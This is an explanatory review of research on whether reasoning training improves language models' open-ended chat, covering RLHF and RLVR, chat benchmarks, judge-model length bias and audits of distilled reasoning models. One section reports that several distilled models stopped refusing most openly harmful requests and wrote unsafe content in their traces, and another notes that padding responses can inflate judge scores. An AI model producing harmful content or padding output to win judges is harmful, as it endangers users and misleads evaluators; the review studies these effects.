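# Does stronger reasoning in language models improve their performance in chat?

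## What would it mean for reasoning to carry over to chat?

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its working at length before it answers. Developers do most of this training on mathematics and computer code, where a program can check the answer. But people also ask chat assistants to soften an email, outline an essay or plan a trip, and these requests have no answer key. Researchers therefore want to know whether training on checkable problems also makes a model better at open-ended conversation, and whether working through a request in writing helps with conversation at all. Their published answers differ, partly because their experiments test different things.

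### From predicting text to answering people

Every model in this literature begins as a base model, a network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). A base model continues text and has not been trained to answer a request and then stop. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave 500 test requests to Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model from Alibaba, and a quarter of its responses ran on until they hit the 4,096-token limit. Developers turn a base model into a chat model through further training, called post-training.

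The simplest kind is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect requests paired with good responses and train the model to make those responses more likely. If the responses begin with a reasoning trace, which is text that works through the request before the final answer, the model learns to write traces too. Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, taught small open models to do this with about 6,000 examples from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They had no access to Gemini's own traces, so they prompted it to write planning passages to use in their place. Researchers call a short round of SFT like this, done before reinforcement learning, a warm start.

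Reinforcement learning does without example responses. The model writes its own, something scores them, and the update makes high-scoring responses more probable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) the score comes from a reward model, a second network that has learned from human preferences which responses people tend to like. An equivalent form of Yin and colleagues' objective is

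$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\,r_\phi(x,y)\;-\;\beta\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt from the training set $\mathcal{D}$, $\pi_\theta$ is the language model with adjustable parameters $\theta$, and $y$ is its response. The reward model $r_\phi$, with fixed parameters $\phi$, gives the prompt and whole response a single score. $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average. The logarithm compares the response's probability under the current model with its probability under $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy that is often the model after SFT. Its average over responses is the KL term (Kullback–Leibler divergence), which measures how far the model has drifted from that copy, and $\beta$ sets how heavily drift is penalized. Without a penalty of this kind, the model may start producing odd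 text that the reward model overrates. In practice the penalty is often small. Bhaskar and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.001, and Yin and colleagues set $\beta$ to zero.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) puts a verifier in the reward model's place. The verifier compares the final answer with a known correct one. In most current versions the model writes a trace $z$ before its response, which gives

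$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\;\mathbb{E}_{(z,y)\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\mathbf{1}\{\mathrm{ans}(y)\equiv a(x)\}\Big]$$

where $\mathrm{ans}(y)$ is the final answer inside the response, $a(x)$ is the reference answer to that prompt, and the bracket $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 when they match and 0 when they don't. Nothing in the formula scores $z$. A muddled trace that ends in the right number earns 1, and an elegant one with a slip in the last line earns 0.

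Three algorithms for these updates recur in the experiments. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) takes pairs of responses and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one, with the frozen reference model as the baseline. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) samples new responses, estimates how much better each one scored than a learned "critic" network predicted, and clips the update to limit how much the model changes in one step. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) drops the critic and instead samples several responses to the same prompt, reinforcing those that score above the group's average.

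### Why a meal plan has no verifier

Suppose someone asks for a week of dinners for a family of four, for no more than $90, and adds that one of them won't eat fish. A program could count the dinners, add up the listed prices and search for the word "salmon", but lentils and rice on all seven nights would pass these checks. The family also wants variety, leftovers they can use in a later meal, and nothing too fiddly for a weekday. For these, there is no $a(x)$ to compare with, because thousands of quite different plans would do.

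A reward model can score the plan because it needs no reference answer. It takes in the request and the whole plan and returns a number. If the people behind its training data tended to reject monotonous plans, the lentil plan will score badly. But the score predicts what people would like, and a plan people like can still cost $110. Bhaskar and colleagues found a similar problem when their chat-trained models did poorly on tests of simple formatting rules. They attribute this to the reward model, which has difficulty detecting whether a response has obeyed an instruction such as "do not use commas".

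A verifier needs a short answer that somebody has already written down, but the subject doesn't have to be mathematics. Yin and colleagues also trained on questions from physics, business, economics and history, each with a reference answer. Their verifier for these questions was a small language model that gave +1 if the final answer matched the reference, 0 if it did not, and −0.5 if it could find no final answer.

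### Three separate claims

Someone who says that reasoning helps chat may mean any of these:

- Reasoning training transfers to chat. A model that has trained on mathematics or code converses better as a result.
- Thinking first improves an existing model's chat. The same model, with no further training, gives better responses when it writes a trace than when it answers directly.
- A model can learn to think usefully about chat requests, if its training rewards it for doing so.

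To test for transfer, researchers measure a model's chat performance before and after reasoning training. But the original model can be a poor baseline. Qwen3-4B-Base scores 4.3 out of 100 on AlpacaEval 2, a common chat benchmark, so almost any training that teaches it to answer and stop will look like progress in chat. A better baseline is a copy of the same model after an equal amount of chat training. Even then, RLVR on mathematics and RLHF on chat differ in both their prompts and the source of their reward, so simply comparing the two models can't show which difference affected chat performance.

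Yin and colleagues designed their experiment around that difficulty. They trained one copy of the model on 5,000 competition problems with a verifier, and another on the same problems in the same order with a reward model scoring the responses. They trained a third copy on 5,000 chat prompts with the reward model. All three used the same optimiser and number of training rounds. A typical mathematics problem is to find the chance that a random arrangement of the digits 2, 3, 5 and 7 makes an odd number. A typical chat prompt asks for cheap places to stay in Hong Kong, though 4.4% of the chat set is mathematics. No copy was trained on chat prompts with a verifier, because requests like the one for a meal plan have no answer key.

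Their models reasoned inside the response and had no separate thinking mode, so the experiment isolates the effects of the reward and the prompts but does not test long hidden traces. Bhaskar and colleagues ran a smaller test on models that had just learned to write traces. They trained these models for 120 update steps on about 8,000 mathematics problems of moderate difficulty and compared them with models trained on chat for the same number of steps.

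Testing the claim about thinking first takes a different experiment, with one model and no training. Researchers have the model answer the same requests with and without a trace, then compare the responses. Many recent models have a thinking mode that makes this easy. If a model lacks one, researchers have to instruct it to think first. Bhaskar and colleagues told Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a large chat model from Meta, to plan each response between two tags before giving it, and its AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 42.0 to 21.8. This result comes from one prompt and one model with no special training in writing traces, so it is limited evidence about models with a built-in thinking mode.

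Whether a model can learn to think about chat is a question about training, and the natural test is a pair of twins. Both start from the same model and see the same prompts and the same reward model. One writes a trace first and the other answers directly. Bhaskar and colleagues trained such pairs on about 7,500 real user requests, and even in the warm start gave both twins the same example responses, with the trace cut out for one of them. The thinking twin's objective takes the trace from RLVR and the reward from RLHF (they write it without the KL term):

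$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\;\mathbb{E}_{(z,y)\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]$$

The reward again depends only on the response, so the trace improves only insofar as it leads to better responses. In one such pair, based on Meta's much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, the version trained to think scored 52.3 on AlpacaEval 2 and the other scored 46.7. In the same paper, then, instructing a large model to think hurt its performance, while training a small model to think helped. The paper also concludes that reasoning learned through RLVR does not generalise well to open-ended tasks. These claims are distinct and can all be true, so evidence for one should not be used to support another.

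### How researchers score a conversation

Nearly all the evidence comes from a handful of benchmarks. Most use a judge model, a language model that reads responses and either scores them or compares them, usually with a fixed set of reference responses from an older model. The table gives the standard setup for each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Requests | Judge | Reference response | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
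| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 instructions | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | Win rate, 0 to 100; 50 is level |
| Arena-Hard v0.1 | 500 hard prompts | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | Win rate, 0 to 100; 50 is level |
| Arena-Hard v2, hard prompts | 253 coding, 247 mathematics | Gemini 2.5 or GPT-4.1 | o3-mini | Win rate, 0 to 100; 50 is level |
| Arena-Hard v2, creative writing | 250 prompts | Gemini 2.5 or GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Win rate, 0 to 100; 50 is level |
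| WildBench | 1,024 real user tasks | GPT-4 Turbo with a checklist | Three models in the original; often GPT-4 Turbo alone | −100 to 100; 0 is level |
| IFEval | 541 prompts | A program | None | Share of instructions or prompts satisfied |
| IFBench | 294 prompts | A program | None | Share of constraints satisfied |
| Creative Writing v3 | 32 prompts | Claude Sonnet | None for the rubric score; other models' responses for the rating | Rubric score, or an Elo rating as in chess |

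AlpacaEval 2 is the easiest of the chat benchmarks. *WildBench* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2024) notes that it asks for simple facts such as the capital of Australia and includes more than 20 requests for recipes, while only 6% of its tasks are coding and 3% mathematics. WildBench itself is built from logs of real conversations between people and chatbots, some of several turns, and keeps the mix of tasks close to the original. The judge receives a checklist of five to ten questions for each task. For a request for a poetic essay of over 1,200 words on the G20 with references to ancient India, the checklist covers the length, the poetry and the references. The judge then compares the response with a reference and scores it 100 if it is much better, 50 if slightly better, 0 if level, −50 if slightly worse and −100 if much worse. An overall score of −10 therefore means that the model did slightly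 worse than the reference on average, not that its responses were bad.

Arena-Hard is less suited to this question because its prompts favour technical work. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) describes how it was built from 200,000 prompts that people had typed into Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between the responses of two anonymous models. A language model rated the prompts for qualities such as specificity, problem-solving and technical accuracy, and the team drew 500 from the topics that rated highest. The judge writes its own solution before comparing two responses, and it sees each pair in both orders because position can affect its verdict. Coding and debugging make up over 57% of v0.1 by Lin and colleagues' count, and the hard half of v2 consists entirely of coding and mathematics. A model trained on mathematics may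 therefore improve on Arena-Hard only because it has become better at mathematics.

The two halves of Arena-Hard v2 can rank models in opposite orders. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) lists scores in which OpenAI's o3-mini, at its high reasoning setting, beats Gemini 2.5 Flash 66.1 to 51.1 on the hard prompts but loses 55.5 to 75.7 on creative writing. An "Arena-Hard v2" result is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which half it comes from. Bhaskar and colleagues, for example, report using 500 prompts, which are the hard half.

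IFEval and IFBench measure something narrower. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) avoids the need for a judge model by restricting IFEval to 25 kinds of instruction that a short program can check, such as a minimum number of words, no commas, or output entirely in JSON. It leaves out requests such as a funny tone, because the standard is unclear. The strict score checks the response as written. The loose score also accepts a response that passes after the program removes asterisks for bold type or an opening line like "Sure, here it is". This avoids penalizing harmless decoration, but it occasionally passes a real failure, such as a response that meets the word limit only once its first line is removed. IFBench, which *MM-IFEval-Pro* (2026) lists among the successors with more varied constraints, includes instructions such as putting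 three numbers in the 22nd sentence. Both benchmarks belong to chat in the sense that users do give such instructions, but a verifier can score the responses. For the family with the meal plan, they would check for "exactly seven bullet points" but not whether anyone would enjoy the food.

Creative Writing v3 is at the other extreme. According to *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), its 32 prompts deliberately target areas where models are known to be weak, including humour, romance and unusual perspectives. The judge scores the writing against a rubric, and separate head-to-head comparisons produce the Elo rating. Bhaskar and colleagues use only the rubric scores, which range from 0 to 100, for 96 story chapters.

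Research groups often substitute a cheaper or newer judge, which changes the scores substantially. Yin and colleagues used Alibaba's Qwen2-72B-Instruct as the judge for AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. When they rescored one model with Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, its AlpacaEval 2 result dropped from 61.2 to 21.9. Scores can therefore be compared within a paper but rarely between papers.

The reference responses matter as much, and they are becoming outdated. Bhaskar and colleagues' best model scores 50.4 on WildBench when compared with GPT-4 Turbo, but −15.8 on the same tasks when compared with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers added the newer reference because they doubted that ever larger wins over GPT-4 Turbo still reflected real improvement.

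Small differences in score may also be noise. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 judge the same 500 pairs of responses from Arena-Hard v2 three times under identical settings. The outcome changed on 21.2% of the prompts, but the changes mostly cancelled out, so the total score moved by only about one point. That was still enough to change the rank of the model being evaluated, which placed 11th, 7th and 11th among 28 models in the three runs.

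All the judged benchmarks give models trained with RLHF an advantage over models trained with RLVR. RLHF trains a model to score well with a reward model that predicts human preference, and these benchmarks use a judge model as a stand-in for human preference. RLVR involves no similar training, and this difference alone would produce some of the gap between the two kinds of model on these tests.

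### Controlling for length and style

Judge models favour long responses. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* by asking GPT-4 Turbo to answer the AlpacaEval instructions either concisely or in as much detail as possible. Its win rate against its own ordinary responses was 22.9% when concise and 64.3% when detailed, so developers could raise a model's leaderboard position by padding its responses.

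Their remedy is a regression that estimates what the win rate would have been if both responses had been equally long. For a tested model $m$, a baseline $b$ and an instruction $x$, they fit

$$P(m\ \text{preferred}) = \mathrm{logistic}\Big(\alpha_m-\alpha_b \;+\; \lambda_{m,b}\tanh\Big(\tfrac{\ell_m-\ell_b}{\mathrm{sd}(\ell_m-\ell_b)}\Big) \;+\; (\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x\Big)$$

The $\alpha$ terms stand for the general quality of the two models. In the middle term, $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$ are the lengths of the responses, sd is the standard deviation of the difference in length, and $\lambda_{m,b}$ is the judge's sensitivity to length for this pair. The tanh function flattens out, so the thousandth extra word counts for less than the first. In the last term, $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of the instruction, and the $\psi$ terms are how strongly each model's results depend on it. After fitting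 the formula, Dubois and colleagues set the middle term to zero and average the resulting probability over all 805 instructions. This average, multiplied by 100, is the length-controlled win rate, which most papers now quote. The concise and detailed versions of GPT-4 Turbo score 41.9 and 51.6 on this measure, and its ranking of models is also closer to the one from human votes on Chatbot Arena.

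Layout also influences judges. Li and colleagues therefore extended the idea for Arena-Hard to style control, which adjusts for a response's length and its density of headings, bold text and lists. They too tried to game their own benchmark, by telling Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to give more detail. This raised its score from 44.5 to 53.5, but with style control on, the detailed version scored 39.8, slightly below the plain version's 41.7. WildBench uses a cruder method, counting a slight win as a tie if the winning response is longer than the other by more than a set number of characters. *SPARD* (2026) notes that Creative Writing v3's scoring also aims to limit length bias.

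The training method changes how much a model writes. In Yin and colleagues' experiment, the typical AlpacaEval response was about 440 tokens long after training with a verifier and 729 after chat training with a reward model. A comparison that didn't correct for length would count part of that difference as quality.

The corrections are imperfect. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) describes a small model whose length-controlled win rate still ranged from 23% to 29% depending on how long it was told to make its responses. The corrections can also remove too much. A shopping list makes a meal plan longer and probably better, but the regression treats any reward associated with length as bias. Comparing models whose responses are about equally long avoids both problems. Bhaskar and colleagues' twins come close to this. In the Llama-3.1-8B pair, reinforcement learning lengthened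 the thinking twin's responses by 170 words on average and the other twin's by 166.

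## Do released reasoning models chat better or worse than ordinary chat models?

In 2025, two research groups gave open reasoning models and ordinary chat models the same requests and compared their scores. Many of the reasoning models were much worse at obeying formatting rules and refusing harmful requests, but their results in conversation and creative writing varied from model to model. Both groups concluded that reasoning models do worse outside mathematics and code, which is a broader claim than their figures support.

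### Four models trained on mathematics

Bhaskar and colleagues tested four small reasoning models. Three of them, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and OpenThinker2-7B, were distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a very large reasoning model, which here means they were trained with SFT on its reasoning traces. The fourth, SimpleRL-Zoo, is the base model Qwen2.5-7B after RLVR on mathematics.

The paper concludes that these models are poor at chat and creative writing. But it mostly compares them with models that the researchers had trained for chat themselves, which doesn't show whether they are worse than ordinary chat models. The paper also gives scores for Meta's and Alibaba's own chat models of the same size, known as instruct models. The table below shows these alongside the reasoning models' scores.

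| Model | Type | WildBench | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2 | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Ordinary | −7.0 | 32.1 | 5.1 | 55.0 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Reasoning | −10.2 | 23.8 | 6.1 | 60.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Ordinary | 22.2 | 37.1 | 10.0 | 49.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Reasoning | −29.8 | 16.2 | 6.3 | 40.1 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | Reasoning | 4.9 | 35.4 | 8.5 | 53.2 |
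| OpenThinker2-7B | Reasoning | 15.8 | 47.7 | 17.5 | 68.4 |

The paper's claim holds on WildBench, where all four reasoning models score below their matching instruct models. It often fails on the other benchmarks, where three of the four reasoning models lead on creative writing, two on Arena-Hard v2 and one on AlpacaEval 2. OpenThinker2-7B beats Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by 10.6 points on AlpacaEval 2 and by 18.6 on creative writing. Its lead on Arena-Hard v2 is weaker evidence about chat, because a high proportion of those prompts are coding and mathematics.

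WildBench probably deserves the most weight, because its tasks come from real conversations. Even there, the gap ranges from 3 points for R1-Distill-Llama-8B to 52 for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, on a scale 200 points wide. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B loses on every test, so it is fair to say that it chats poorly, but it isn't fair to say the same of OpenThinker2-7B. The paper also overstates its own models' lead. It puts their average lead over the mathematics models at 10 to 25 points, but their lead over OpenThinker2-7B is only 5 to 17.

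Bhaskar and colleagues present these results as evidence about RLVR, but only one of the four models, SimpleRL-Zoo, was trained with it. SimpleRL-Zoo scores 17 points below Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on WildBench, less than 2 points below it on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard v2, and slightly above it on creative writing. The other three models were trained by imitation. Huan and colleagues (2025) audited over 20 models and found that imitation has different side effects from reinforcement learning.

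### Larger models and a wider set of tests

In *Trade-offs in Large Reasoning Models*, Zhao, Sui and colleagues (2025) audited models with 7 billion to 671 billion parameters, using four benchmarks to measure helpfulness. MMLU-Pro has 12,000 hard questions from many academic subjects. LiveBench has frequently updated questions with known answers, and the researchers removed those on mathematics, coding and reasoning. IFEval uses a program to check whether responses follow simple instructions. Only MT-Bench resembles chat. It consists of multi-turn conversations, and GPT-4o scored the responses from 1 to 10.

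The harmlessness tests measured how often a model refused harmful requests, again with GPT-4o as the judge. The requests in StrongReject are open, while those in WildJailbreak are disguised, for example as role-play. In the table, each distilled model's scores follow those of the instruct model it started from.

| Distilled model | Started from | MMLU-Pro | LiveBench | IFEval | MT-Bench | StrongReject | WildJailbreak |
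|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenThinker-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 54.4 → 39.0 | 36.3 → 20.8 | 67.8 → 34.2 | 7.94 → 7.33 | 95.2 → 37.3 | 10.7 → 12.5 |
| OpenThinker-32B | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 67.1 → 58.1 | 53.9 → 45.5 | 77.3 → 54.2 | 8.32 → 8.16 | 95.0 → 46.0 | 13.3 → 5.8 |
| s1.1-32B | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 67.1 → 43.8 | 53.9 → 34.4 | 77.3 → 37.3 | 8.32 → 7.98 | 95.0 → 49.4 | 13.3 → 4.9 |
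| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70.5 → 71.6 | 60.3 → 54.1 | 89.8 → 76.9 | 8.11 → 8.03 | 95.6 → 89.2 | 19.5 → 28.3 |

IFEval scores fell by 13 to 40 points, and three of the four models went from refusing almost every openly harmful request to refusing fewer than half. Results on disguised requests were mixed, with two of the distilled models refusing more of them than before. On these requests, the traces contained unsafe material more often than the responses did. For R1-Distill-Llama-70B, GPT-4o judged about 80% of traces and 72% of responses unsafe.

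MT-Bench scores changed little, with four declines of 0.08 to 0.61 points on a ten-point scale. OpenThinker-7B scores 7.33 in this comparison but 7.58 in another table in the same paper, a difference larger than two of the four declines. Zhao and colleagues list open-ended dialogue among the things their benchmarks do not capture, so their audit is much better evidence about instruction following and safety than about conversation.

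An instruction failure can also be trivial. In one LiveBench task, a user asks for the first five steps for installing a toilet, followed by a set phrase that includes the words "give you next steps". R1-Distill-Llama-70B wrote five sensible steps but failed because it then wrote "give you the next steps". Someone installing a toilet wouldn't care about the extra word, but a program expecting the exact phrase might fail. MathIF directly tests how well models follow instructions during mathematical reasoning.

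The researchers could not measure whether chat performance declined in the two models trained with large-scale reinforcement learning, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and Alibaba's QwQ-32B, because the audit includes no ordinary chat versions of them. These two models have the highest MT-Bench scores, 8.68 and 8.51. All the measured losses are in distilled models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

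### Shortening or removing the trace

Zhao and colleagues then changed how much the reasoning models thought, without retraining them. In Zero-Thinking, they inserted the marker that closes the reasoning trace right after the request, so the model had to answer immediately. In Less-Thinking, they inserted it after 10% to 90% of the original trace. In Summary-Thinking, GPT-4o condensed the trace and the model answered from the summary.

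Zero-Thinking made all five models tested refuse more harmful requests. OpenThinker-32B's refusal rate on StrongReject rose from 46.0% to 88.5%, and R1-Distill-Llama-70B's on WildJailbreak rose from 28.3% to 89.1%. The instruct model that R1-Distill-Llama-70B was built on refused 19.5% on WildJailbreak. These rates cover only harmful requests, so they don't measure whether the models also began to refuse harmless ones.

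Four of the five models scored lower on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge, when they skipped the reasoning trace. R1-Distill-Llama-70B fell from 71.6 to 41.2. Skipping the trace mostly had little effect on conversation. R1-Distill-Llama-70B's MT-Bench score dropped from 8.03 to 7.33, but the other four models' scores changed by 0.2 or less, and QwQ-32B did slightly better without its trace.

Summary-Thinking helped s1.1-32B most. Its IFEval score rose from 37.3 to 54.2, still well below the original 77.3, and its MMLU-Pro score rose from 43.8 to 69.6, slightly above that of the instruct model it started from. This suggests that s1.1-32B still had the knowledge that MMLU-Pro tests, though some of the improvement may have come from GPT-4o, which wrote the summaries. The benefit to helpfulness was not consistent across the five models, although the paper says it was. IFEval scores improved for only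 two of them and LiveBench scores for only one, and no MT-Bench score changed by more than 0.16.

With Less-Thinking, the best stopping point differed from test to test, and the full trace was usually not the best. But with six cut-offs to choose from, one of them will often beat the full trace by luck. The researchers also found that reasoning models tended to produce longer traces where they did worse than their ordinary counterparts. On MT-Bench, QwQ-32B's traces averaged 2,191 tokens where it did worse and 1,288 where it did better. The researchers take this as a sign that long reasoning can do harm, but harder requests could cause both the longer traces and the worse responses.

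### What else differs between the models

More reasoning training doesn't always lead to larger losses. s1.1-32B and OpenThinker-32B allow a rough comparison, because both started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and learned from DeepSeek-R1's traces. s1.1-32B trained on 1,000 examples and OpenThinker-32B on 114,000, yet s1.1-32B lost more on all four helpfulness tests. The data or the training recipe must therefore matter as well as the amount of reasoning. R1-Distill-Llama-70B lost least, and a quarter of its 800,000 training examples were general examples rather than reasoning problems. But it is also the largest of the distilled models, so comparing these released models can't separate the effect of its data from that of its size.

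The starting models also differ. DeepSeek built R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a math model, so some of its large deficit on WildBench may predate its reasoning training. SimpleRL-Zoo started from a base model with no chat training. OpenThinker2-7B started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and did best of the four, possibly because it kept some of that model's chat ability.

Companies usually train their instruct models on human preferences, and later SFT on mathematical traces may also undo part of that training. Some of the loss seems repairable. When Bhaskar and colleagues gave OpenThinker2-7B their own chat training, its WildBench score rose from 15.8 to 21.7, almost level with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

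Reasoning models whose developers included chat in the later stages of training do far better than the early distilled ones. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of fully open models, lists AlpacaEval 2 scores for several models of about 32 billion parameters. Among the reasoning models, the distilled R1-Distill-Qwen-32B scores 26.2, while Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B Thinking scores 80.9. Olmo 3.1 32B Think, which had preference training and then reinforcement learning on both checkable problems and general chat, scores 69.1. Among the ordinary models, Google's Gemma 3 27B scores 65.5 and Qwen2.5-32B scores 81.9, but the table lists the same score for Qwen2.5-32B on IFEval, so one of its two figures may be a copying error.

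Differences in model age can also make these comparisons misleading. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) reports that three early reasoning models, o1, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, were worse at emotional support than newer chat models. It first attributed the gap to reasoning, but withdrew that explanation after turning thinking on and off within individual models made no clear difference.

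### Models in 2026

An audit of this kind is now hard to repeat because few leading assistants are still ordinary chat models. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) tested 17 chatbots on conversations about suicidal thoughts and found that, by default, 15 of them reasoned in at least 75% of their replies. The exceptions were Kimi K3, at 38%, and ChatGPT's default model, at under 1%. The median length of the reasoning ranged from 48 tokens for Claude Sonnet 5 to 1,187 for Kimi K3 in the replies where it reasoned. *PersonaChatBench* (2026), a chat benchmark from October, covers 20 assistants but turned thinking off for only one, so it can't compare reasoning models with a group of ordinary ones.

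The closest substitute is to compare the reasoning and ordinary versions a developer releases of the same model. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) compared models from the same series on theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe or want. The reasoning versions did better on ToMBench, but they did worse in every pairing on ToMATO and in most pairings on a third benchmark. These tests have correct answers, so they cover only one part of good conversation.

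Human votes cover the whole of it. Arena (2026), the current name of Chatbot Arena, ranked 427 models on everyday chat on 22 November. In three sibling pairs from 2025, the ordinary version ranks higher:

| Model | Rank of ordinary version | Rank of reasoning version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B (July 2025) | 136 | 173 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 174 | 208 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 257 | 312 |

Siblings share a base model, which removes a major confound, but their developers still trained them differently afterwards. Ranks can also exaggerate the differences between models with similar ratings. The first twelve models on the same list all run at high reasoning settings, but they are mostly the newest models from the largest companies, so reasoning may not be why they rank so high.

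A comparison that uses expert questions also tends to favour reasoning models more than one that uses everyday requests. Arena's *Studying the Frontier*, which uses votes up to December 2025, gives each model one rating for general prompts and another for the hardest prompts from expert users. The median reasoning model rated 15 points higher on the expert prompts than on the general ones, while the median ordinary model rated 9 points lower.

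## Does reinforcement learning on mathematics improve conversation?

Released models differ in too many ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of mathematics training, so some researchers train copies of one model and change one thing at a time. In these experiments, reinforcement learning on mathematics greatly raised the chat scores of base models but had little or no effect on the scores of models that could already chat. Training on chat requests raised chat scores much further and usually improved mathematics too.

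### Varying the prompts and the reward separately

Yin and colleagues trained eight copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, including the three trained on mathematics or chat, that differ only in their prompts and reward. Each copy made 15 passes over 5,000 prompts, which took about three hours on eight graphics processors. Some of the other copies used multi-domain prompts, which are mostly science and engineering questions. The chat prompts come from UltraFeedback, a public collection of requests to assistants. About a quarter concern technology and computing, and the rest cover literature, food, travel, business and many other subjects.

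Each cell below gives the AlpacaEval 2 score and then the Arena-Hard v0.1 score. The base model scored 4.3 and 26.5. For the mixed runs in the verifier column, the verifier scored responses to prompts with reference answers, and the reward model scored responses to chat prompts.

| Prompts | Verifier | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 29.9 / 64.2 | 34.3 / 65.8 |
| Multi-domain | 35.1 / 65.9 | 47.8 / 73.7 |
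| Half mathematics, half chat | 46.5 / 76.3 | 54.0 / 76.6 |
| Half multi-domain, half chat | 43.6 / 72.9 | Not run |
| Chat | Not possible | 61.2 / 79.4 |

Reinforcement learning on mathematics with a verifier raised AlpacaEval 2 scores by 25.6 points, while reinforcement learning on chat with a reward model raised them by 56.9. On Arena-Hard, the gains were 37.7 and 52.9 points, respectively. The gain from mathematics training was 45% as large as the gain from chat training on AlpacaEval 2 and 71% as large on Arena-Hard.

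The share is probably higher on Arena-Hard partly because many of its prompts involve coding. Mathematics training raised the model's score on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from 58.5 to 82.9, as much as chat training did. The 45% from AlpacaEval 2 is therefore the better guide to ordinary conversation.

That 45% also depends on when training stops. The mathematics run improved little on AlpacaEval 2 after five passes, scoring 27.2 at that point, 29.7 after ten and 29.9 after fifteen. The chat run scored 42.4, 45.1 and 61.2 at the same points, so the share was 62% after ten passes. The share also depends on the reward model, since the chat run scored about 54 on AlpacaEval 2 when Yin and colleagues repeated it with two smaller reward models, which would put the share at 52%. All these scores come from a single judge model, although a second judge also ranked chat training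 above verifier training.

### Is it the prompts or the reward?

The mathematics and chat runs at opposite corners of the table are 31.3 points apart on AlpacaEval 2. Changing the reward while keeping the mathematics prompts accounts for 4.4 points, and then changing the prompts accounts for the other 26.9. On Arena-Hard, the change of reward accounts for 1.6 points and the change of prompts for 13.6. For this model, training on chat prompts mattered far more than using a reward model.

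The choice of reward made more difference on the multi-domain prompts, where switching to the reward model added 12.7 points on AlpacaEval 2. Yin and colleagues suggest that responses to these questions can vary more in ways other than the final answer. Two correct explanations of an economics question can differ in clarity and detail, so a reward model can score one higher, whereas two correct solutions to a competition problem may look much alike.

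The two runs that used only a verifier gained 26 and 31 points on AlpacaEval 2, so the claim in their summary that gains in open-ended conversation require a reward model is too strong. The multi-domain run with a verifier scored slightly higher than the mathematics run with a reward model. But every run that scored above 36 used both a reward model and prompts from outside mathematics.

Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. Yin and colleagues repeated only one of these runs with a different random seed, the run that mixed mathematics and chat under the reward model. The two runs scored 52.5 and 54.0 on AlpacaEval 2, and 77.0 and 76.6 on Arena-Hard. The 1.6-point effect of the reward on Arena-Hard is therefore too small to rely on.

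*From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026) describes one way to use a verifier on chat prompts, the combination marked "Not possible" in the table. A language model takes the reference response for each open-ended instruction and turns it into elements of content and style that can be checked. This works only for instructions that already have a good reference response.

### Would more subjects help?

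If mathematics is too narrow, training on many subjects might carry over better to conversation. The multi-domain prompts come from a dataset that Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025) built for *General-Reasoner*. The researchers started with about 5 million instructions from the web, traced them back to pages with human-written answers, and used Google's Gemini models to pick out questions with short, checkable answers. Gemini then attempted each question eight times, and the researchers discarded those it always or never got right, which left about 230,000 questions in subjects from physics to finance.

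Checking the answers was harder than in mathematics. If the reference answer is 4.9 J, a rule that compares text will reject "4.9 N·m", which is the same quantity. Of 50,000 answers that Gemini marked correct, the rules accepted only 22%. Ma and colleagues instead trained a small language model to compare answers, and it accepted 79%.

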